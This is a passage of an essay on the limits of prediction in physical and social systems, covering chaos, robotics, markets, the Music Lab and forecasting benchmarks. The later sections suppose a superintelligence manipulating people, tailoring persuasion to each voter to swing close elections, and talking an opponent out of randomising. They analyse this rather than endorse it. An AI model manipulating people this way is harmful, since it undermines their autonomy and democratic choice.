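One objection in the comments on the post was that physics did not build its record by swapping hard questions for easy ones. Physicists set out to explain how the heavens move and how objects travel, later took on heat, electricity and the atom, and largely succeeded. The authors agreed that their hypotheses can't explain the size of the gap, but replied that people forget most of the physical questions that led nowhere. Another commenter noted that evolution also gave us intuitive physics, such as a rough sense of where a thrown rock will land, so the easy gains have already been made in both physical and social prediction.

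Others blamed the researchers or their incentives. The public badly wants answers about psychology and nutrition and rewards people who claim to have them, whereas planetary scientists can work from limited data without that pressure. One commenter suggested that social scientists are less able than physicists on average. If either explanation is right, some of the gap comes from the forecasters and would shrink if better ones replaced them.

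The objection about physics' original questions seems strong against the argument about whole disciplines, but has less force against the argument about the two examples. Even if physics is more predictable overall, comparing its best case with one of the worst social cases will exaggerate the difference.

### Physical systems nobody can predict

A double pendulum is a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Its equations are short and it doesn't react to forecasts, but if someone swings it hard, nobody can predict where it will be pointing several seconds later. Its motion is chaotic, so small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially.

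If the error starts at e₀ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is e₀ multiplied by e^(λt), where e is the constant 2.718. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast stays within the stated error:

horizon = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, better measurements extend it surprisingly little. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems. Then λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by (ln 1,000)/λ, or about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase in error takes about ten doublings. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more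 accurate than the originals.

| System | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Extra horizon from measuring 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, swung hard | 0.3 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Weather, if errors double every two days | 6.6 days | 20 days |
| Inner solar system | about 10 million years | about 30 million years |

The pendulum figures use a growth rate of 7.5 per second, which Troy Shinbrot and colleagues measured in 1992. At that rate, an error the width of an atom reaches ten centimetres in less than three seconds. The solar system figures come from calculations Jacques Laskar published in 1989. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows in 100 million years to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years about 2,500 times, with starting values for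 Mercury's orbit that differed by less than a metre. In about 1% of the runs, the orbit became so elongated that Mercury could hit Venus or fall into the Sun.

The rocket is predictable because its flight takes only a few days, which is short compared with the time errors need to become serious, and because navigators keep correcting the prediction with new measurements. The law of gravity alone doesn't make it predictable, since the planets obey the same law. The same engineers would do much worse at predicting where an abandoned rocket stage would be after many close passes by the Earth and Moon.

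The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details are not, which is why climate records remain useful when a weather forecast fails. But as AI Impacts points out, the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably. The same essay reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it leaves open whether the whole brain does. If it does, people are unpredictable partly for the same reason as the pendulum.

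Physical prediction can fail even without measurement error. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can act as a computer. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory, and the forces shift and change these digits as a program would. Whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then equivalent to whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every program, so no method can always predict whether Moore's particle will enter the region, even if we know its starting position and the forces exactly.

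This particle will never occur in practice, because the slightest disturbance would wipe out the later digits. But the perfectly rational players who cannot learn to predict each other are just as idealised. If impossibility theorems count as evidence that people are harder to predict than physical systems, Moore's theorem should count as evidence against that claim.

### Why robots find housework hard

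Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* quotes the complaint that robots can get to Mars but can't pick up the groceries. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in a 1988 book. Many tasks that people find hard, such as playing chess, have been easy for computers, while tasks that people do without thinking, such as picking up a chess piece, have been difficult.

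The usual explanation resembles "fruit in the hand". *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that our ancestors handled objects every day but rarely had to calculate integrals. Evolution therefore tuned our brains for this work, and we can't explain the skill well enough to program it into a machine. Text from the internet doesn't fill the gap, because people don't write instructions for how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan.

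Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, draws a stronger conclusion. He has long argued that language is the easier problem and that systems trained mainly on text understand the physical world less well than a cat does. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which aims to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He sees this as a better route to advanced AI. One of his arguments compares the data a child takes in with the data used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight alone. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data, and that text would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

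Results from early 2026 mostly fitted this view. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that mobile robots were already delivering food and inspecting pipelines commercially, but that most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the lab. They argue that this is because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. By this standard, a flight to the Moon is an easy physical task, since the craft coasts without meeting obstacles or touching anything. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports similar results from Stanford's AI Index. The best system succeeded 89.4% of the time on a widely used set of simulated tasks, but completed only 12.4% of tasks on a benchmark built around 1,000 realistic household activities.

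Robots then improved quickly. In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) described a robot that tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, despite having almost no training data on air fryers. It partly completed the task on a single command, and did much better when someone talked it through the steps. In September, the robot maker Figure tested a new model in 30 homes from which it had collected no data. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%). Without the company's large-scale pretraining, the success rate was 9%.

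General-purpose language models have improved even faster. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test in which OpenAI's model controlled a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second at robot control, ahead of every system designed for the purpose.

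This counts against LeCun's view that such models are badly suited to the physical world, though perhaps not by much. Playground, which evaluates robot software, suspects that AI companies have been training the newest models specifically to control robots, so their success may not come from text. The models are also bad at many chores. In one benchmark that uses real robots, the leading model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that the leader would finish about nine in ten a year from now if progress continued at its pace since September.

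A simulated test shows which physical tasks remain difficult. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and it succeeded every time at playing a set melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

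Machines built for one chore can do better. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a French robot that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5%, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Success rates like these are much better evidence than videos, since a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts (Newman, 2026, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*).

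Folding a towel is a purely physical problem, because a towel has no beliefs or strategy to predict. Machines could solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad before they could reliably put away laundry. This example of Moravec's paradox is good evidence that physical tasks can be very hard for machines. It is weaker evidence that they are harder than social tasks, because the paradox is mostly about how physical skill compares with chess and mathematics, not with predicting or persuading people.

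Robots also struggle to load a dishwasher for a different reason than people struggle to predict a share price. Nearly any adult can load a dishwasher, so robots have a lot of room to improve, whereas no amount of practice has taught anyone to predict the direction of a share price nine times out of ten. Robots seem to need more data and better training, and the results since September suggest that they are getting both.

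### Fairer comparisons

If the physical example is a rocket, the social one should also be a routine prediction that people have arranged to make easy. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a good one in 1987. A stranger phones from Arizona and invites him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will be on. The stranger can now predict where Fodor's body will be several days later and thousands of miles away, and can meet him at the airport. Fodor might fall ill or miss the flight, but the prediction will usually be right, and the stranger needs no equations or tracking stations to make it.

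Drivers make predictions like this all the time. Anyone who crosses a junction on a green light trusts their life to the prediction that drivers on the other road will stop at red. Drivers act on their beliefs about each other, as Holmes and Moriarty did, but here this makes people easier to predict instead of harder. If you expect the other drivers to go on green, you have a strong reason to stop on red, so the prediction that drivers will obey the lights becomes more accurate as more people believe it.

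Large numbers make behavior easier to predict too, as they do with gases. In 1909 the Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out how to predict the load on a telephone exchange without knowing why anyone was calling. If many people decide independently whether to call and the average is 10,000 calls an hour, the actual number will typically be within about 100 of that, or 1%. Planners can treat queues and rush-hour traffic in a similar way. The method fails when people copy each other, as in a bank run, because their choices are no longer independent.

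These cases fit the conclusion of *Reflexivity and fragility*, a philosophy paper on what makes prediction succeed or fail in the human sciences. Reflexivity means that studying something changes it, as a published forecast can. Fragility means that the relations a forecaster relies on hold only now and then. The paper goes through cases with and without each and concludes that fragility is what matters. For example, stopping at red lights is very robust even though it involves a great deal of mutual expectation, while a gust of wind is fragile even though it involves none.

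Gusts are a good physical counterpart to the share price. Physicists have known the equations for flowing air since the nineteenth century, but they can't predict how hard the wind will gust at a street corner at exactly three o'clock. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that turbulence may be even less predictable than the horizon formula suggests, because small eddies change faster than large ones. In the standard theory, an eddy half the size lasts about 63% as long. An error in the tiniest eddies spreads to eddies twice as large, then to eddies twice as large again. It reaches the largest eddies after at most 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or about 2.7, times their lifetime. Measuring smaller eddies adds only tiny terms to this sum. If the largest gusts last a minute, no instrument would let us forecast an individual gust more than about three minutes ahead.

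A forecaster looking an hour ahead can predict an individual gust no better than a share price, and possibly a little worse. The average strength of the gusts is much easier to predict, just as the typical size of a share's movements is easier to predict than their direction.

Physical laws still differ from patterns in share prices, which tend to fade once someone publishes them. The law Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 for how the energy of turbulence is divided between large and small eddies works as well now as it did then, although every specialist knows it.

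## When more intelligence improves a prediction and when it cannot

When forecasters keep getting something wrong, they may lack ability, or there may be no pattern left to find. Nobody can guess a fair coin's flips correctly more than half the time in the long run, and practice doesn't help because every way of guessing has the same average score. If hourly changes in a share price are as random as coin flips, their unpredictability is no evidence that predicting people takes great intelligence.

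Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, offer a way to tell the two cases apart. They point out that 55% accuracy would be excellent for predicting whether a share will rise from its past returns, and terrible for predicting the motion of the Earth. So they compare a theory's error with the smallest error anyone could achieve from the same information:

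completeness = (error of naive guessing − error of the theory) / (error of naive guessing − smallest possible error)

To estimate the smallest possible error, they group earlier cases in which the known facts were identical and use the best single prediction for each group. The error that remains is the irreducible uncertainty. This method needs a lot of data. The leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the possible improvement over guessing, although its predictions still had large errors. The best theory they tested of how people imitate coin tosses was only 24% complete, so a better theory could improve on guessing about four times as much without any new information.

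"Irreducible" always means irreducible with the information available. Someone who measured a coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb could predict the toss better than chance, as Farmer's wearable computer did with roulette.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match, suppose B shows heads 60% of the time and each choice is independent of the ones before. If A plays heads with probability q, A wins with probability

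0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is largest when q is 1, so A should always play heads, which wins 60% of the time. If A copied B by playing heads 60% of the time, A would win only 52% of the time. No amount of intelligence would get A above 60%. If B shows heads half the time, the formula becomes 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever A does.

B may also have a habit that is harder to see. Suppose B shows heads half the time overall but switches sides in 60% of rounds. If A only counts heads, A will find nothing to exploit, but if A remembers B's last choice and plays the opposite, A will win 60% of the time. A longer memory can raise A's best possible win rate further if B's choices also depend on earlier rounds.

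A can't be sure of having found every pattern in B's moves. B might be reading off the binary digits of pi, starting from the millionth. These look like coin tosses in ordinary statistical tests, but if A worked out where they came from, A could win every round. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia write in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) that randomising your own moves can be easy, while recognising that an opponent's moves aren't random "can be arbitrarily hard". So failing to predict someone never proves by itself that nothing is left to predict. To prove that, we need to know how they choose, for example that they are tossing a coin.

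### Machines that outguess people

People's choices are less random than flips of a fair coin. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. That edge is small, but it wasn't luck. If his colleagues had flipped fair coins, the machine's wins would typically have been within about 50 of half the rounds, but they were 320 above half.

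Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how it worked. The machine classified the player's situation by three facts: whether she won the round before last, whether she then repeated her choice or switched, and whether she won the last round. For each of the eight possible situations, it stored whether she had repeated her choice or switched the last two times that situation came up. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine bet that she would do it again. Otherwise it played at random.

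In a 1953 memo quoted by LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that the machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". Von Neumann's method is to play at random. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins a similar game by judging how clever his opponent is.

The two machines played each other, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, they got almost the same result, 55.8 to 44.2 on average in games of 100 rounds. They also wrote a program that searches for longer repeated patterns, and it beat Shannon's by an average of 113.7 to 86.3 over 200 rounds.

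Tian and colleagues' own program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. It assumes that people reason a few steps about what the other player will do, as Nagel's students did, and that they change the number of steps after winning or losing. It estimates each player's habits during the game. With only two possible moves, the choices repeat every four steps of reasoning, so a player who reasons four steps further makes the same choice.

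The computer scientist Scott Aaronson got good results with a much cruder program. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, he recalls asking people to press "f" or "d" while his program predicted the next key. It was right about 70% of the time, and he couldn't beat it even though he knew exactly how it worked. But it was right exactly 50% of the time for one student, who said he "just used his free will".

A more careful test gave a lower figure. In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked 34 volunteers to each type a sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones, as randomly as they could, and collected over a hundred more sequences from people playing against a computer. The best models predicted about 64% of choices correctly. Logistic regression, small neural networks and simulated quantum circuits all levelled off at about the same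 accuracy, and one of the circuits had only eight adjustable parameters. Giving the models more than the last three or four choices didn't improve their predictions. A handful of volunteers typed sequences so close to random that no model predicted them better than chance.

When such different methods level off together, they have probably extracted nearly all they can from the same information. A forecaster who could also watch the volunteers' faces might do better. But as the task stands, eight numbers seem to be enough to predict people nearly as well as possible, so mastering it can't require general intelligence.

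It is less clear whether people become harder to predict when they have an opponent. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* reports that people's moves in rock-paper-scissors can become statistically indistinguishable from the output of a random number generator. The gain in randomness disappeared outside the game. Bocharov and colleagues found little difference between sequences from a game and sequences people typed alone. The effect of opponents is much clearer in financial markets.

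### Why a known rise tomorrow happens today

Suppose a share costs $100 today and everyone knows that it will cost $110 tomorrow. Anyone who buys at $100 will make a profit, and nobody who owns the share wants to sell at that price. Buyers therefore bid the price up today until no profit is left, at about $110, so the expected rise happens a day early.

The same argument works when traders know only the odds. Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $120 if regulators approve its new drug and $80 if they don't, and traders think the chances are equal. If they care only about the average outcome, the price is $100. Then a leaked trial result raises the chance of approval to 75%, and the price immediately rises to 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = $110. A trader who reads the news later can predict that the price will go up, and will be right 75% of the time. But if she buys a share, she gains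 $10 when she is right and loses $30 when she is wrong, so on average she makes nothing. The direction of a price can therefore be predictable in an efficient market, even though predicting it earns no profit on average.

Paul Samuelson proved a general version in 1965, in *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He considered contracts to buy something, such as wheat, on a fixed later date. Suppose that the price of the contract always equals traders' best estimate of what wheat will cost on that date:

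contract price today = E[final wheat price | information today]

Here E means the average over everything that could happen. Traders will have more information tomorrow and a new estimate. But the average of the estimates they might have tomorrow must equal today's, because if they expected to raise their estimate tomorrow, they should already have done so. So the expected change in the contract price is zero. This holds even if the price of wheat itself follows a predictable pattern, such as falling after every harvest, because the contract price already allows for it.

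In a 1970 review, Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" the available information. He distinguished three versions, in which the information is past prices, everything public, or everything anyone knows. The evidence mostly supported the first two, but company insiders could beat the market with private information. Efficiency is hard to test because shares earn a return for risk and for waiting. A researcher who finds predictable profits has to decide whether the market is inefficient or the profits are payment for a risk she has measured badly.

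"Efficient" is a confusing word for this because it suggests that prices are always right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the dangers of superintelligence, would prefer "inexploitable". *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the book's website, describes a forecaster as efficient relative to you if you can't predict how its forecasts will be wrong. Prices may be efficient relative to nearly all individual traders and still contain errors that a better trader could find.

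### Why prices can't be perfectly efficient

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that a market can't stay perfectly efficient when information costs money to gather. If prices already reflected all the information, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect no information, and research would become very profitable.

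The market can settle somewhere in between. Suppose research costs a firm $1 million a year, and the firms that do it split earnings of $10 million equally. With five firms, each earns $2 million, so others have a reason to join. With twenty, each earns $500,000, which is less than the research costs, so some give up. With ten, the earnings just cover the cost. The research keeps prices nearly right, but they must stay wrong by enough for firms to earn back what they spend on it.

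In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, this works because prices also move for reasons unrelated to information, such as a fund selling shares to raise cash. Other traders therefore can't work out exactly what the researchers know by watching the price.

### Difficulty that other traders create

A trader's profit depends on how much better she is than other traders. If they all became twice as good at forecasting, prices would become more accurate, but the average trader wouldn't beat the market by any more than before. Any trader who hadn't improved with the rest would find it harder to make money. By contrast, gusts of wind would not become harder to predict if every meteorologist became twice as good at forecasting.

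The blog post *Does Reciprocal Modeling Lead to Chaos or Collaboration?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to evolution. In a contest, you gain an advantage only by predicting better than your opponent does. When people cooperate, as drivers do at a junction, they benefit from predicting each other well, even if neither predicts better than the other.

Share prices are hard to predict partly because traders have already applied so much intelligence to predicting them. A machine much better than today's traders might find patterns that everyone has missed and make a fortune, at least until its own trades moved prices and removed the patterns. Or it might find very little, because competition has already removed nearly every pattern worth finding. The low accuracy of today's predictions is consistent with both possibilities.

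The stock market is itself a very good predictor of share prices. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the market as an example of narrow intelligence because it beats nearly any individual at this one task. That counts somewhat against the idea that superhuman social prediction requires a generally intelligent machine. But the market gets its ability from many generally intelligent traders, so it doesn't show that a simple machine could do the same.

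### One music chart, run eight times

Some social outcomes may be unpredictable even when nobody is trying to outguess anyone. The best evidence comes from the Music Lab, an online experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

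The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. In one experiment the songs were arranged randomly. In a second, with new participants, they were listed in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of other people's downloads.

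Downloads in the independent group served as a measure of song quality. In the eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less popular, and different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. Both the inequality in popularity and the differences between worlds were greater when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

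The researchers released the same songs in eight separate worlds, which let them measure a limit on accuracy that forecasters normally can't observe. Someone who predicted the hits from the songs alone would have to make the same forecast for every world. Since the charts differed between worlds, even the best such forecast would be wrong in many of them.

A bag of coloured balls shows how this happens. The bag starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball without looking and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but before the first draw every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 100 draws, the final share is much easier to predict. If the bag is then about half red, the final share will typically be within about five percentage points of that.

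The experiment is strong evidence that knowing everything about a product may not be enough to predict its success. But it doesn't show that hits are unpredictable at every stage, because forecasters could wait for the first few hundred downloads and then predict the chart much better. Teenagers choosing free songs by unknown bands may also copy each other more than people making important decisions do.

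### How much room is there above humans?

People who accept that such limits exist still disagree about how much a superintelligence could improve on human performance. AI Impacts describes two kinds of task on which it could do little better than humans. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, like forecasting the weather much more than ten days ahead. If chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate us. AI Impacts also grants that many other tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.

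The standard reply is that prediction can have a limit without humans being near it. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, supports this with results from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers predicted political and economic events. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, since some spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5% also made them less accurate, so the difference between 3% and 4% was informative.

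Sotala also cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found good performance among astronomers, weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stock brokers. Most of the second group judge or predict people, but Shanteau attributed the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas a psychologist may never find out. If Shanteau is right, a machine that learned from thousands of recorded outcomes could do much better than the professionals do now, even where their own experience has taught them little.

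Persuasion and politics are harder cases. Sceptics think both have low skill ceilings. Famous politicians usually rise to power once or twice and rarely succeed repeatedly in different political systems, so they may mostly have been the right person at the right time. Good salespeople, on this view, owe much of their success to finding willing customers and making many attempts. Skills with very high ceilings, such as chess, tend to have clear rules and little noise, unlike politics.

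These observations compare people with each other, so they are weak evidence about what a machine could do. No politician has been able to talk privately with every voter and choose different arguments for each. A small effect could also matter if it reached enough people. Persuading one voter in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election. The sceptics have a good case against the idea that a clever enough argument could persuade anyone of anything, but their case that superhuman persuasion would not matter is weaker.

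### Predicting and steering

Even when prediction is tightly limited, an agent can sometimes achieve a lot by steering, which means acting to make a chosen outcome happen. The stranger from Arizona could hardly have guessed where Fodor would be the following Tuesday, but could determine where he would be by inviting him.

Prediction and steering also differ in how we can judge them. Two excellent forecasters with the same information should give nearly the same forecast, and we can score both against what happens. But two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war steer towards opposite results. If Anyone Builds It illustrates steering with the chess program Stockfish, which beats human players whichever moves they choose. Someone watching can be almost certain that Stockfish will win, even if they can't predict a single move.

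Steering well often doesn't require the hardest predictions. A traveller who packs an umbrella doesn't need to know whether it will rain. Some trading firms offer to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01, and can earn the difference thousands of times a day without forecasting the next price move. They still have to predict some things, such as how often they will trade with someone who knows more than they do, because steering always requires some idea of what one's own actions will do.

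Someone who can steer events can also create an outcome that a forecaster couldn't foresee. In a 2008 follow-up to the Music Lab, Salganik and Watts showed new participants a chart that reversed the songs' popularity. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so this influence had limits too.

Steering can improve prediction as well. A forecaster who can run an experiment or ask a question can get new information, which may raise a limit on accuracy that looked fixed. But other people can steer too, and some will resist being predicted. In matching pennies, if a player chooses by tossing a fair coin, every opponent has a 50% chance of winning, even a superintelligent one. To do better, the opponent would have to change the game, perhaps by convincing her that she no longer needs the coin.

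## How well physical and social outcomes are predicted today

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline and a forecast horizon. Someone in Phoenix who predicts a dry day every day will be right about nine times in ten without any skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting by language models, points out that the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before.

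### Weather

The natural baseline for a temperature forecast is the normal temperature for the time of year. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports figures for forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 2025, the typical error of its five-day forecasts for the US Midwest was 2.74°C, while actual temperatures typically differed from normal by 5.89°C. R² compares squared errors, so it is 1 − (2.74/5.89)², or 78%. In Siberia, the typical error was 4.74°C and the typical departure from normal was 7.07°C, which gives an R² of 55%.

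Those forecasts came from a physics-based model, which solves equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather. They use the present state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then use that prediction to make the next one. Physics-based forecasting has cut five-day errors in the temperature about 1.5 km up by 40% since 1985, and Haiden finds that ECMWF's AI model cuts them by another 10%. The AI model's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables out to 15 days, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

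If forecast errors double every two days, cutting them by 10% extends the horizon by only about seven hours. This fits the finding in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) that AI models lead by about a third of a day in predicting large-scale weather patterns. The paper also reports that this lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on recent data.

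AI weather models are still improving quickly. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's latest model is about 5% better than the one it published little more than a year earlier, and equates this to six extra hours of useful forecast. Traditionally, the useful forecast range grew by about a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. Over six weeks in the summer of 2026, the new model also beat ECMWF's AI system by about 10% in the first week of the forecast.

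*Beyond the record* (2026) found that four AI systems predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based model, even though AI systems learn from past weather, which contains nothing quite like a new record. The AI systems' error scores were 18 to 34% lower two days ahead and 2 to 10% lower ten days ahead. One of the four did worse than the physics-based model on record winds. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also found that AI models predicted record heat better at every lead time it tested.

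### The limit of weather prediction

Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, though some later estimates went as high as 23 days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit is further off. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to make two forecasts for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the difference. This cut the error in ten-day forecasts by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts that they adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

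Nobody could do this in real time, because the adjustments use the weather being forecast. They may also have cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes instead of bringing the starting conditions closer to the true state of the atmosphere. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, and the improvement peaked at 21%, four days ahead. Some of the correction therefore seems to be real, but probably much less than the 86% suggests.

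It is also unclear whether AI models are suitable for finding the limit. In the real atmosphere, as in Lorenz's account of turbulence, the smallest errors grow fastest. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models lack this effect, and they think the models' accuracy has the same cause. The models' training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn how those processes usually affect large-scale weather without inheriting their rapid error growth. Pangu-Weather stays skilful for 9.3 days when it predicts in 24-hour steps. With one-hour steps, its errors grow more like those of a physics-based model, and it stays skilful for only 2.0 days.

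The one-hour version also has to repeat its step 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. But when AI systems were given only the large-scale variables in a simplified model of the atmosphere, their errors mostly grew slowly even with very short steps, so the number of steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the 30-day result may reflect GraphCast's behavior more than the weather's predictability. In practice, even average conditions remain very difficult to forecast for the third and fourth weeks.

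### Share prices

A share's average monthly return is so small compared with its ups and downs that predicting zero every month is a good baseline. In 2020, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu tested machine learning against this baseline, using more than 900 predictors for nearly 30,000 US shares. Their best neural network had an R² of 0.40% for the next month's return. If returns follow bell curves, that corresponds to getting the direction right about 52% of the time. An ordinary linear regression on the same predictors scored −3.46%, so its errors were larger than those from predicting zero.

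R² depends heavily on the baseline. Gu and his co-authors point out that each share's own past average is a worse forecast than zero, and that using it as the baseline would raise every method's R² by about three percentage points, more than seven times the best model's R² against a forecast of zero.

Returns over a few seconds are much more predictable. Yacine Aït-Sahalia and colleagues reported in 2022 that machine learning could predict returns over the next five seconds with an R² of around 10%. This is partly because traders can see the orders waiting in the market. If sellers are offering far more shares than buyers want at the current price, the price will probably fall, but not instantly. Most traders can't profit from this, though. Someone who buys at $100.01 when they can only sell at $99.99 would lose two cents a share if prices didn't move, so correctly predicting a rise of half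 a cent isn't enough to make a profit.

Trading costs also reduce the value of monthly forecasts. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found that much of the profit from machine learning comes from shares that are expensive or difficult to trade, such as those of very small companies. Competition removes some of the remaining profit. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT could predict the next day's returns from news headlines, but that the profits declined as more investors adopted language models.

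The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known live test of language models as traders in October and November 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek's model gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 last, and the six models lost 28% on average. Bitcoin ended the period close to where it started, so holding it would have beaten four of the six. Fees added to the losses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro traded so often that it paid about $1,300 in fees.

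Qwen's gain is no evidence of skill. The models traded with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses. If such an account typically moves 5% a day, luck alone will typically move it about 21% over 17 days, and the luckiest of six independent accounts will finish about 26% ahead on average. Nof1 then ran a two-week contest in US shares, which was also too short to settle much. An unreleased version of xAI's Grok made about 12% and was the only model to make money overall.

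*LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 language models for 50 days as they managed simulated portfolios at live prices. Models with higher scores for general ability did not reliably earn more. All of these models are now out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that some AI forecasting start-ups say they can beat stock and prediction markets, but these are the companies' own claims about products they sell.

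### Life outcomes and online posts

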